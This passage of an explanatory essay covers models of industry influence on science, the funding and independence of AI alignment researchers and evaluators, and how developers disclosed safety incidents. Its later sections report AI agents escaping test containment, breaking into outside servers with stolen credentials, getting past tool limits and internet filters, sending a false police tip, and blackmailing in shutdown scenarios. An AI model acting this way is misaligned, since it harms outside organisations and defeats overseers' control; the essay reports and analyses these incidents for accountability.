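*How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) extended this idea to a whole community of scientists that learns over time. The scientists in the model choose between an old action that succeeds half the time and a new one that succeeds slightly more often, say 55% of the time. They know only that the new action's success rate is either 55% or 45%. For cigarettes, the old action might be smoking, the new action might be quitting, and success would mean staying healthy.

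The simulation also includes policy makers, who run no trials and begin by doubting the new action, and a propagandist who wants them to keep doubting it. In each round:

1. Scientists who think the new action is probably better try it a fixed number of times. The others stay with the old one and learn nothing new.
2. Scientists revise their beliefs by Bayes' rule, using their own results and those of the colleagues they are connected to.
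3. Policy makers do the same with results from the scientists they listen to.
4. The propagandist looks at everyone's results and sends the policy makers only those in which the new action did worse than the old one.

Each success with the new action multiplies the odds in its favour by 0.55/0.45, and each failure divides them by the same amount. Six successes in ten trials therefore multiply the odds by about 1.5, and four successes divide them by the same factor, so a policy maker who sees one result of each kind ends up with the same odds as before.

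With ten trials each, about 26% of scientists testing the new action will get fewer than five successes by chance. If 20 scientists are testing it, the propagandist has about five discouraging results to pass on in every round. A policy maker who listens to only two scientists will receive two, probably encouraging, results from them and about five discouraging ones from the propagandist.

In simulations with these numbers, policy makers who listened to few scientists became convinced of the wrong answer while every scientist was more than 99% sure of the right one. Listening to more scientists helped. Larger studies and a bigger difference between the two actions also helped, because both made misleading results rarer. But adding scientists often made matters worse if policy makers did not listen to more of them, because the propagandist then had more results to choose from.

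Weatherall and colleagues also let the propagandist run its own trials, with the same methods as everyone else, and publish only the results it liked. Its best strategy was to make the studies as small as possible. One study with 1,000 trials would almost certainly favour the new action. If the propagandist ran 1,000 single-trial studies instead, the new action would fail in about 450 of them, and it could publish only those. When the scientific community was large and the question difficult, passing on other people's results often worked better than running its own trials and cost much less.

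Both methods rely on selective reporting, and neither requires a false result. The researchers found that even a well-meaning journalist could have a similar but milder effect. When policy makers got all their information from a journalist who reported one result for each side in every round, they still moved towards the truth, but more slowly than if the journalist had picked two results at random.

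Several assumptions favour the propagandist. The policy makers in the model never suspect that anyone has filtered the evidence, and they can count the same result twice, once from the scientist and once from the propagandist. Without the double counting, the propagandist was weaker, especially against policy makers who listened to many scientists. Real officials can ask for unpublished studies or discount a company's mailings. The simulations show that selective reporting can mislead rational people, but they can't show how much it contributed to the delay over cigarettes.

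### Industrial selection

The propagandist in that model deceives policy makers without interfering with the scientists. That fits tobacco, but lead and opioids need a different explanation because the experts themselves were wrong in those cases. Holman and Bruner (2017), in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection*, offer one based on a group of heart drugs.

An irregular heartbeat, or arrhythmia, comes before most heart attacks. In the late 1970s, some cardiologists therefore thought that drugs to suppress arrhythmias would prevent heart attacks. Bernard Lown's group at Harvard was cautious and judged the drugs by whether patients died. Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle judged them by whether the heartbeat became more regular, which cost much less to measure and took days or weeks instead of years.

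Drug companies funded researchers who used the quicker measure. When Winkle found signs of deadly side effects and began stricter tests, the companies cancelled his contracts. Morganroth did not change his views when he began working with the industry. The funding let him publish a great deal, and he later chaired an industry-organised conference on how the Food and Drug Administration should evaluate the drugs. Eventually, even researchers without industry money adopted the quicker measure.

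In 1989 a large randomised trial found that the drugs increased deaths. Estimates of the total deaths they caused range from tens of thousands to hundreds of thousands. Many industry-funded researchers played leading roles in the trial, so it is hard to believe they had been hiding the danger.

Holman and Bruner built a model to test whether funding alone could produce this outcome. In it, 20 researchers compare a drug with no treatment. No treatment succeeds 50% of the time, compared with 45% for the drug. Each researcher measures success differently, so the success rates for both options vary by researcher around the true rates. Some methods make the drug look better than it is.

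The researchers share results and update their beliefs honestly, as in the other model. When one retires, a newcomer learns a method from one of those who remain, and is more likely to learn from someone who runs many trials. The company looks for researchers whose methods make the drug look good enough, and pays for them to run more trials.

Suppose that 19 researchers remain after one retires, each running 75 trials a round, and that the company pays for 100 extra trials for each of the four whose methods favour the drug. The chance that the newcomer learns one of those four methods is then

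(4 × 175) / (4 × 175 + 15 × 75) ≈ 38%

Without the company's money, the figure would have been 4 in 19, or 21%. The favourable methods become more common with each retirement, although nobody has changed their method or misreported a result.

In the simulations, even small amounts of industry funding made the community much less likely to settle on the right answer. The funding had this effect only when researchers' methods varied, because if they all measured success in the same way, the company had nobody to select.

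Public money did not necessarily help. When a public agency funded the most productive researchers, it often chose those whom the company had already made productive, and the community did worse. The community did better if the agency ignored industry-funded work when judging applicants. Requiring researchers to disclose conflicts and keep the freedom to publish would not solve this problem, because the researchers in the model are already independent and honest.

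### Criticisms of the models

The company in Holman and Bruner's model knows from the start how strongly each researcher's method favours the drug. Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto objected that nobody could know this, and suspected that the assumption produced the result. In their own model, a company chooses among 100 scientists and starts with no information about them. It funds some of them, sees what they find, and becomes more likely to fund those who produce favourable results. It makes half of its choices at random to keep learning about the others.

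The researchers were surprised that the company could still prevent the scientists from agreeing on the truth. When methods varied enough, it could move most of the scientists to the wrong answer. This result makes industrial selection more plausible, since a drug company can easily see who published what last year. But the company in this model could fund as many scientists as it liked, which few real companies can do.

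They also tested a second funder that chose scientists at random. This partly protected the community, because the company then needed a greater variety of methods to have the same effect. Under most practical proposals for funding lotteries, funders would remove weak applications and draw from the rest. Ignoring industry-funded work is difficult because an agency often can't tell who paid for what, and the researchers argue that a lottery would avoid this problem.

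Beyermann (2025), in *Bending pharmaceutical science*, suggests that rules about the evidence a drug needs before it can go on sale also protect research, because they leave companies fewer acceptable methods to choose from. But he concludes that the available evidence can't settle whether a market without such rules would let companies distort drug research. The heart drugs also illustrate that regulation helps only if the required method measures the right thing.

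A more general criticism is that the models' results may depend on how they represent communication. *Why Models of Scientific Communication Disagree* (Assaad, 2025) compared three kinds of communication in one simulation. Scientists could pass on their evidence, average their beliefs with their colleagues', or state which side they were on. Under identical conditions the results differed greatly, and stating a side usually made groups less accurate than not communicating at all. The models of selective reporting and industrial selection both assume that scientists pass on evidence in full. Real scientists communicate in all three ways, so the exact numbers from these models deserve little trust.

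At least one model that uses a different method supports the general finding. *Industry influencing collective scientific reasoning* (Schöppl, 2025) models scientists who exchange arguments. One kind of industry influence directed research towards experiments that were unlikely to reveal much, and another passed on only misleading results from private studies. Even with very optimistic assumptions about the scientists, industry influence remained a plausible threat. Directing research towards uninformative experiments resembles how the Council for Tobacco Research steered research. *Industrial Distraction* (O'Connor and Freeborn, 2025) describes that steering as using accurate and often high-quality research to mislead.

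### Technology companies

*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) argues that the same mechanisms already affect research on social media and AI. Unlike cigarette makers, technology companies collect data about their products' effects on people as part of running those products, and outsiders often can't get the data. The companies' own scientists usually need permission to publish.

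One of their examples concerns the standards that researchers at Meta, Facebook's owner, used for statistical significance. A study of benefits to well-being accepted results with a *p*-value below 0.1, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least that large less than 10% of the time. A collaboration studying possible harm to the 2020 election used a stricter standard. It found that people who left the platform cast 2.6% fewer votes for Donald Trump, with a *p*-value of 0.015. After correcting for the number of outcomes tested, the researchers got a *p*-value of 0.076 and treated the result as not significant.

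The correction was sound practice, but together the two standards made it easier to establish a benefit than a harm. Different teams doing different kinds of study may have chosen these standards for ordinary reasons, and a reader would have to compare several papers to notice the difference.

Unpublished failures are even harder to notice. Facebook employees reported that hate speech fell after the company banned several important accounts. Hate speech was also falling on other platforms at the time, so the ban may have had less effect than it appeared to. The company had probably tried other measures before the ban, but Bak-Coleman and colleagues knew of no published Facebook study of a measure that had failed or made things worse. An outsider would need to know how many other measures the company had tested, and what happened each time, to judge the reported result.

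## Who pays, employs and grants access to alignment researchers

Alignment researchers are developer-embedded if they work for the company whose AI systems they assess, or depend on it for money or access. This includes a professor whose laboratory depends on the developer's grant and a charity that needs the developer's permission to test a new model. Counting only the developer's employees therefore understates how many researchers depend on it.

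### Researchers and papers

*The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), by Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla, compares large technology companies with tobacco companies and includes the best-known early count of AI professors with technology company funding. Among professors at four leading universities whose funding they could trace, more than half had taken money from large technology companies. The count predates ChatGPT and covers AI researchers in general, not alignment researchers specifically.

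Headcounts of alignment researchers are still rough. A September 2025 tally came to about 620 full-time jobs in technical AI safety, of which about 90, or one in seven, were at Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. These numbers were estimates based largely on organisations' websites. The tally included only 15 people at OpenAI, and 10 at a university centre where a researcher put the number at about 18. The four companies' true share could be well above or below one in seven.

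*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the Social Science Research Council, compares five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with six American universities. Between January 2020 and March 2025, the eleven institutions published 1,178 papers on the safety and reliability of generative AI. The companies accounted for 383 of them, or about a third.

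The researchers took most papers from a public database and added others from the websites of Anthropic and OpenAI. They used an OpenAI model to help decide which papers were about safety and to sort those into eight categories. For most of the analysis, they divided credit for joint papers. If two of a paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, for example, the company was credited with half the paper and half its citations.

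After this adjustment, the companies had 1,527 papers on generative AI and the universities had 3,578. Safety made up 16% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities', so the companies' share of the safety papers was roughly

(0.16 × 1,527) / (0.16 × 1,527 + 0.12 × 3,578) ≈ 36%

The study covered only part of the field. It left out every other university, along with the charities and government institutes that work on safety, and including them would lower the developers' share. But it also could not count research that companies did not publish. On this evidence, developers produce a large minority of published safety research.

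Their papers are cited much more than that share suggests. Across all generative AI research, the companies had 30% of the papers but 60% of the citations, with an average of 78 citations per paper compared with 22 for university papers. In safety research, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations than any of the six universities.

A few papers can dominate such citation totals. The dataset missed about 13,000 citations of a 2022 OpenAI paper on training models with human feedback, while the OpenAI papers it included had 17,709 citations in total. Citations are good evidence that other researchers use the companies' methods, but people also cite work they disagree with.

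The companies published mostly on alignment and on testing models before release, while universities produced almost all the research on bias. Strauss and colleagues also searched titles and abstracts for words associated with particular risks.

| Subject | University papers | Company papers |
|---|---|---|
| Medical uses | 53 | 9 |
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 |
| Financial uses | 36 | 9 |
| Accuracy, including invented facts | 28 | 24 |
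| Flattery, persuasion and other behaviour | 16 | 6 |
| Disclosure, auditing and standards | 15 | 7 |

Together, these and two smaller subjects made up 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities'. Strauss and colleagues say the companies severely neglect such risks, partly for commercial reasons and partly because concern about human extinction has drawn attention to the models themselves. But the universities neglected them nearly as much, and the companies devoted about twice as large a share of their papers to accuracy as the universities did. The search was also crude. It counted a medical paper only if the title or abstract mentioned hospitals, clinicians or health insurance, so it would miss one that referred only to patients.

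The study recorded the papers' topics but not their conclusions, so it can't show whether company researchers judge their own models too favourably. Testing that would require comparing company and outside researchers' assessments of the same models, much as Barnes and Bero compared reviews on passive smoking.

Employees at many AI developers also hold shares or options in their company. Anthropic has been publicly traded since November 2026, so bad news about Claude's safety can quickly reduce the wealth of the employees who study it.

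### Philanthropic and public money

Much of the money for research outside the AI companies comes from one philanthropic organisation, Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Its main funder is the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a 2026 newsletter essay, says Coefficient Giving has directed about $336 million to AI safety research since 2017, or 30% to 40% of all tracked funding.

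Those percentages imply a total of roughly $0.8 billion to $1.1 billion over nine years, which presumably leaves out most of what developers spend on their own staff. No comparable figure exists for developers, whose accounts do not normally separate alignment from other research.

The essay's totals are unreliable. It later gives the same $336 million figure for Coefficient Giving's spending on all causes since 2011, and it describes $37.8 billion as roughly seven times that amount, when it is more than a hundred times as much. But Coefficient Giving's post "AI safety and security need more funders" supports the essay's broader point about concentration.

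An organisation that depends on a few large grants can report very different revenue from one year to the next. Redwood Research, a non-profit laboratory that tests safety methods, reported revenue of $10 million in 2023 and $22,060 in 2024, when it spent $2.9 million. The drop doesn't prove that anyone withdrew support, because American charities often record a multi-year grant as revenue in the year the funder promises it. A laboratory that relies on a few large grants would still have reason to worry about what its main funder thought of its work.

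Philanthropic money also has links to developers. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), joined Anthropic's technical staff in January 2025 and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. The essay reports no evidence that his job has influenced Coefficient Giving's grants. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, which the essay estimated at up to $37.8 billion before the company went public. They have not named the recipients. If 3% of that sum went to AI safety, it would exceed the essay's implied total for the past nine years, and the money would come from Anthropic's success.

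Some public funding programmes also have private backers, including AI developers. The US National Science Foundation's $10.9 million AI safety programme was a partnership with Open Philanthropy. In Britain, the AI Security Institute's Alignment Project began in 2025 with £15 million for outside researchers, and its backers included Anthropic and Amazon Web Services. If a public body chooses the projects, it can protect researchers from a donor's preferences, but the size of the fund still depends partly on developers.

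### Disclosing conflicts of interest

An employee's affiliation normally appears at the top of a paper. Readers are less likely to learn about grants, shares, free use of models or a spouse's job.

More than 150 philosophers have signed an open letter asking journals in their field to require authors to disclose ties to AI companies. They want the rule to cover close personal relationships with employees and to apply to papers already in print. *Philosophy's Alignment Problem*, an essay by a philosopher who has taken no AI industry money, supports the basic rule but argues that those two demands go too far.

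The essay explains that disclosure matters even when every reader can check an argument, because a philosopher may give a weak objection several pages and a strong one two sentences, or leave out an awkward question. Disclosure would help a reader notice this in a single paper, but it would not prevent industrial selection.

The essay also argues that industry money has not made philosophers favourable to AI. Most published work on AI ethics is critical, and the author thinks journals and grant committees reward criticism. Academics also have personal reasons to dislike a technology that makes teaching harder and could lower their status. These are good reasons to ask about all outside funding, including grants from foundations with political aims. But philosophy is a poor guide to alignment research, where many leading authors work for AI companies.

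### What outsiders can test

Anyone can pay to use a released model through its developer's servers. Outsiders can send it thousands of questions and publish the answers, but they see only its output, and the developer can change the model at any time. They need the developer's permission to test an unreleased model or to examine a closed model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour.

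Developers also control the training data, training records, internal test results, incident reports and usage logs. Strauss and colleagues conclude that this makes it nearly impossible to verify safety claims independently.

A calculation shows why the logs matter. Suppose a model does something dangerous in one out of every 10,000 conversations. An outside team that runs 1,000 realistic test conversations has only about a 10% chance of seeing it even once:

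1 − (1 − 1/10,000)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.095

A developer with logs of ten million conversations would have about 1,000 examples of the behaviour. The outsiders could do better if they guessed what triggers it, but having the logs would help them guess.

Downloadable models solve some of these problems. Researchers who have the weights can inspect the model's internal calculations as it answers, retrain it, remove its safeguards and repeat an experiment exactly. No company can withdraw a copy they have. A university team could, for instance, train such a model to deceive people and then test whether a proposed lie detector catches its lies.

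But these models trail the best closed ones by some months, so a problem that appears only in the most capable systems may affect the public before outsiders can study it this way. Developers also often release the weights without the full training data or records, which makes it hard to find out why a behaviour arose. Few universities could afford the computing power to train a comparable model from scratch.

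### Evaluators and their funding

Evaluators are organisations that test models for dangerous abilities or behaviour. The British government pays for one of them, the UK AI Security Institute, which grew out of a taskforce set up in 2023 with £100 million of public money. Its staff don't depend on developers for their salaries, but the institute has relied on voluntary agreements with developers to test models before release. It has still published results unflattering to developers, such as the case in which Claude invented a second user to win over a software maintainer.

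METR, an American non-profit, relies on donations. Its predecessor received about $1.5 million from Open Philanthropy in 2022, but METR has since looked for a wider range of donors, including the Pew Charitable Trusts, according to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*. METR has said it does not take payment from developers for its evaluations, although it has accepted free access and computing credits. It has acknowledged that no law requires companies to give outsiders the access they need for safety tests.

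In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees access similar to that of its own staff, including company equipment, desks in its offices and use of its internal tools. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety because some information would help attackers or competitors. METR can examine such material and publish a reasoned conclusion.

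*Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions. But Anthropic can require METR to remove certain sensitive details, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). These terms are much better than the veto Ethyl obtained over the Bureau of Mines in 1924. How much protection they offer will depend on how often Anthropic requires removals and whether METR tells readers when it does.

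Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff and too many personal ties to the company, and because Anthropic can end the arrangement whenever it likes. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but Gyges points out that METR has no comparable authority.

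Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies. METR also disclosed that it works in Constellation, a shared research centre that hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges presents this as an admission that METR is close to Anthropic, but the passage he quotes refers to AI companies in general. He is right that accountants face stricter rules. Disclosing social ties does not remove them, and an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to step aside.

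*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that other critics attack some evaluators for their links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good. Many people in that movement fear that AI will cause a catastrophe, so these links could lead an evaluator to exaggerate a danger as easily as to overlook one.

SaferAI, an organisation that rates companies' safety practices, has a more direct connection to Anthropic. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* reports that SaferAI's main funder is Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first large investment round and is an observer on its board. An Anthropic researcher also advises SaferAI on its projects, including its rating method. Anthropic consistently ranks first in the ratings.

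Anthropic may have earned its ranking, and SaferAI has also lowered the company's score, from 2.2 out of 5 to 1.9 and then to the equivalent of 1.7. (The essay counts three reductions, but these figures show two.) We can't tell from the ranking or the reductions whether the money matters, because nobody knows how a rater with no connection to Anthropic would have scored it on the same evidence. The essay says SaferAI has not published a conflict-of-interest policy, and doing so could help readers.

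Anthropic also pays the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside the company. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that when Anthropic announced the arrangement in September 2026, it said pooled industry money or government funding would be better. Anthropic's conditions for independence include that evaluators hold no equity in the company and do not depend on it financially. Accenture has many other clients and can survive without this contract. But in December 2025 the two companies announced a partnership to sell services built on Claude, so Accenture also has a commercial interest in Claude's reputation.

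### The auditors promised under the White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of oversight:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use.
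2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them.

The accord is voluntary and creates no new legal duties. In December the companies agreed to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls in place by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

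Each company will choose and hire its own auditor. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) objects that the accord does not define who is qualified, what counts as independence or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could hire a firm that helped design the controls, or agree on a scope so narrow that it left out the main risks. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary by another auditor, makes a similar case for rules, which would also keep careful firms from losing business to careless ones. Both auditors have an interest in stricter requirements, which could bring established firms more work, but the gap they describe is real.

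Companies also choose and pay their financial auditors, but US law limits what else those auditors may sell to a publicly traded client, and a public board inspects their work. Without similar rules for AI, a company could talk to several honest firms and pick the one whose methods suited it best.

A properly conducted audit can also leave open the most important question, whether the model is aligned. Audits under the accord check whether a company's controls work. Suppose a developer promises to review every action its model takes on outside websites. An auditor could confirm that the reviews happen without learning whether the model behaves differently when it detects them. No established test can show that a highly capable model is aligned, and Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for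 evaluating them.

### The European Commission's powers

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the parts of the EU's AI Act that cover general-purpose models, such as those behind Claude and ChatGPT. It can demand documents from a developer. It can also evaluate a model without the developer's invitation if the documents don't show whether the developer is obeying the law, or if the Commission wants to investigate a risk serious enough to affect the whole EU market.

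The Commission can ask for access to a model, including its source code, through the developer's servers or by other technical means. It can also appoint independent experts to do the testing, so the developer doesn't choose the evaluator or the questions. A company that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Even with these powers, the Commission needs people who can test the most advanced models, and many of those people work for developers or for evaluators who rely on developers' cooperation. The Act also exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service, so it is less clear whether the Commission could examine a model that a company is still testing in-house.

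## How AI developers have handled unwelcome safety findings

A developer is usually the first to learn of a fault in its own model, often before it releases the model, and then decides whether to publish the finding. Since 2025 several developers have been accused of withholding or delaying unwelcome findings. Some of them have also published striking evidence against their own models.

### Publication approval at Google DeepMind

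In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. Its report drew on seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). "Strategic" papers on generative AI had to wait six months before publication, and researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth releasing. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) quotes one researcher who could not imagine the company now publishing the transformer papers, which introduced the design behind current language models.

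Rules like these mainly protect trade secrets. But one employee told the Financial Times that DeepMind had stopped a paper showing that its Gemini model was less capable or less safe than competing models, particularly OpenAI's GPT-4. The same employee said DeepMind had blocked a paper on weaknesses in ChatGPT because releasing it might look hostile. DeepMind answered that its teams could still publish under its new policies, and a person close to the company said it did not block papers about security flaws. Both claims about blocked papers come from one anonymous source, and outsiders can't judge the quality of either paper.

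Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 but took more than a month to publish a detailed account of its safety tests, a delay that can be verified because the dates are public. Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*, reported in August that 60 lawmakers had objected to the late report. DeepMind replied that it was keeping its public commitments and that outside testers had examined the model.

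The publication rules may also have led some staff to leave DeepMind. In August 2026 it was hiring about two researchers and advanced engineers for every one who left, down from about 12, according to figures from the research firm Zeki in Fortune (2026). Zeki's analysts suggested that the rules had made the laboratory less attractive to people who wanted to publish. DeepMind did not comment. Of those who left, a quarter went to Anthropic and 21% to Meta, but the figures don't show why they moved, and competitors were also offering a lot of money.

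### Departures from OpenAI's economic research team

In December 2025 WIRED reported, citing four people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI had become more guarded about publishing research on AI's economic harms, such as the jobs it might replace. At least two members of the economic research team had resigned. One of them, Tom Cunningham, left that September after warning colleagues that the team was drifting towards advocacy, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Faces Scrutiny Over Economic Research as Departures Highlight Publishing Limits*. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* adds that he then joined METR, the non-profit evaluator.

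OpenAI said its economists still published rigorous analysis. After Cunningham left, Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, wrote in a memo that the company should build solutions to AI's problems as well as identify them. That is a normal ambition for a business, but if economists take it as guidance on what to study, OpenAI's published research will become more reassuring even if every paper is sound. The research was about employment, not alignment, so the case is evidence of how OpenAI treats research in general but only weak evidence of how it treats its safety teams.

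### The dismissals at OpenAI in October 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment. The agents used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, to get information they needed for a task. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August.

About a month later, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on the company's own investigation of the break-in, and Korbak was METR's technical contact, according to Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager. The Wall Street Journal reported the dismissals on 1 October, and a week later the three published a letter giving their side.

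Korbak said OpenAI told him verbally, but not in writing, that it was firing him because of how he communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job. Wang said OpenAI accused her of opening an executive's email. She said the company had given her access for recruiting and its IT staff had not acted on her request to remove it. The letter also denied that the three had told The Information, a news site, about concerns over whether OpenAI could still monitor its Astra model.

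OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers and said it had found a pattern of misconduct in how they handled sensitive information. The dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", the company said in a statement quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI did not disclose the specific violations.

Both accounts could be partly true, since an employee who helps an auditor can also break a confidentiality rule. METR's report had already been public for a month, so the dismissals can't have suppressed it, but they could hinder later investigations. Korbak said a guard took his badge and walked him out of the building, and colleagues who heard about that may tell the next evaluator less.

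The three feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR, but OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, lists METR among four outside organisations in a pilot programme. The terms appear much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that chief executive Sam Altman had promised, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

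### Break-ins that the victims had not noticed

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. In one incident, 15 real systems installed a malicious software package that was available for about an hour. In another, a research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded the system was not part of the exercise.

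Anthropic said in Fortune (2026) that none of the affected organisations had detected the intrusions before it told them. The public would therefore probably never have learned of the intrusions if Anthropic had kept quiet, so its disclosure is some of the best evidence of candour by a developer. However, OpenAI revealed the Hugging Face break-in in the same month, which gave Anthropic reason to expect questions about its own tests.

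Anthropic had found the three incidents by having an AI agent search about 141,000 test transcripts. In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, its staff came across a set that the search had missed. That set included a fourth incident, from January 2026, which Anthropic disclosed on 9 September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The company then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. This wider search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity.

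The wider search found all four incidents again, which is some evidence that it worked. A search that missed half of all such incidents would have had only about a 6% chance (0.5⁴) of catching all four. But its designers already knew what those incidents looked like, so it could still have missed an unfamiliar kind. Anthropic also relied on Claude to review Claude's behaviour.

### The false police tip

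Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes less serious actions on real websites. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server and submitted a sensitive form that it should not have. It also bypassed token and fee requirements for accessing data, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on its web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic said the effects were minimal, but it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

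On 18 July, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out, and the model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* reports that Anthropic notified the police on 7 October, 81 days later. The tip had ended up in spam, but the police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

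Such a delay may happen partly because the company failed to notice the problem, which calls for better monitoring, and partly because it decided to wait. A company can help readers distinguish the two by publishing the date it first knew of the problem.

Anthropic left the organisations' names and some details of each case out of its report, partly at the organisations' request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. These precautions are sensible, but they mean most readers have to rely on Anthropic's judgement that little harm resulted. The police could give their own view because Anthropic had told them.

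Anthropic did not control the release of another set of results. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had gone beyond the intended scope of the institute's tests in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access and tested the model without the safeguards used on Anthropic's generally released models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) appeared 80 days later alongside an independent report, so readers could compare the company's interpretation with somebody else's.

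### OpenAI's training pauses

On 20 July 2026, OpenAI admitted in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* that its pre-deployment evaluations had missed new kinds of failure, which its staff saw while making limited use of a model trained for long tasks. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to design new evaluations. This admission is more useful than a report of one model's misbehaviour, because it gives readers a reason to trust other models' passes on the old tests less.

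In August OpenAI announced a pause in some of its work. Altman told a newsletter that the company's unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment", a phrase from which outsiders cannot learn what the models did or how often. Anthropic argued that its own safeguards prevented the kinds of behaviour that might require such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

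OpenAI gave much more detail about its next pause. On 20 September an agent was looking for information in a training environment that restricted internet access. After failing to reach a search engine directly, it found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates website names into numerical addresses, and used it to contact a public chatbot. The Chinese newspaper 北京商报 reported in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) that an automatic monitor raised an alarm within 15 minutes and human reviewers received it within another three. Training already penalised this kind of escape, and OpenAI decided not to restart the run.

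OpenAI disclosed on 25 September that a model had escaped containment five days earlier, and announced that it had paused training and evaluation of its newest models. A kill switch also failed, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, OpenAI said it now runs its most advanced training without live internet access and has a central system that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

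Five days is fast, and it was unflattering to admit that penalties had not prevented the escape. But the escape involved a research model, and ChatGPT kept running throughout, so OpenAI risked less than if it had reported a similar fault in a product. News of the three dismissals broke six days after this disclosure. Someone who knew about only one of these events would form a very different opinion of how OpenAI handles bad news.

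### Published test results and tests of competitors

Developers also publish unwelcome results when they release a model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), the test report for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, was the company's first to include a detailed alignment assessment. According to The Jerusalem Post, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail or similar misconduct in as many as 96% of scenarios in tests set in a simulated company. In one scenario, it read emails suggesting the company would shut it down, and threatened to reveal a fictional executive's affair.

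The researchers built these scenarios to provoke misbehaviour, so 96% is not an estimate of how often Claude blackmails people in ordinary use. Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on the original blackmail tests, but success on new tests would be stronger evidence, because published scenarios can end up in a later model's training data. In 2026 Anthropic also published case studies of models altering records, hiding a code change and mislabelling a transcript.

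The blackmail research found similar behaviour in other developers' models. A company has a reason to look for faults in a competitor's product and no reason to hide them, though it may choose tests that its own model passes.

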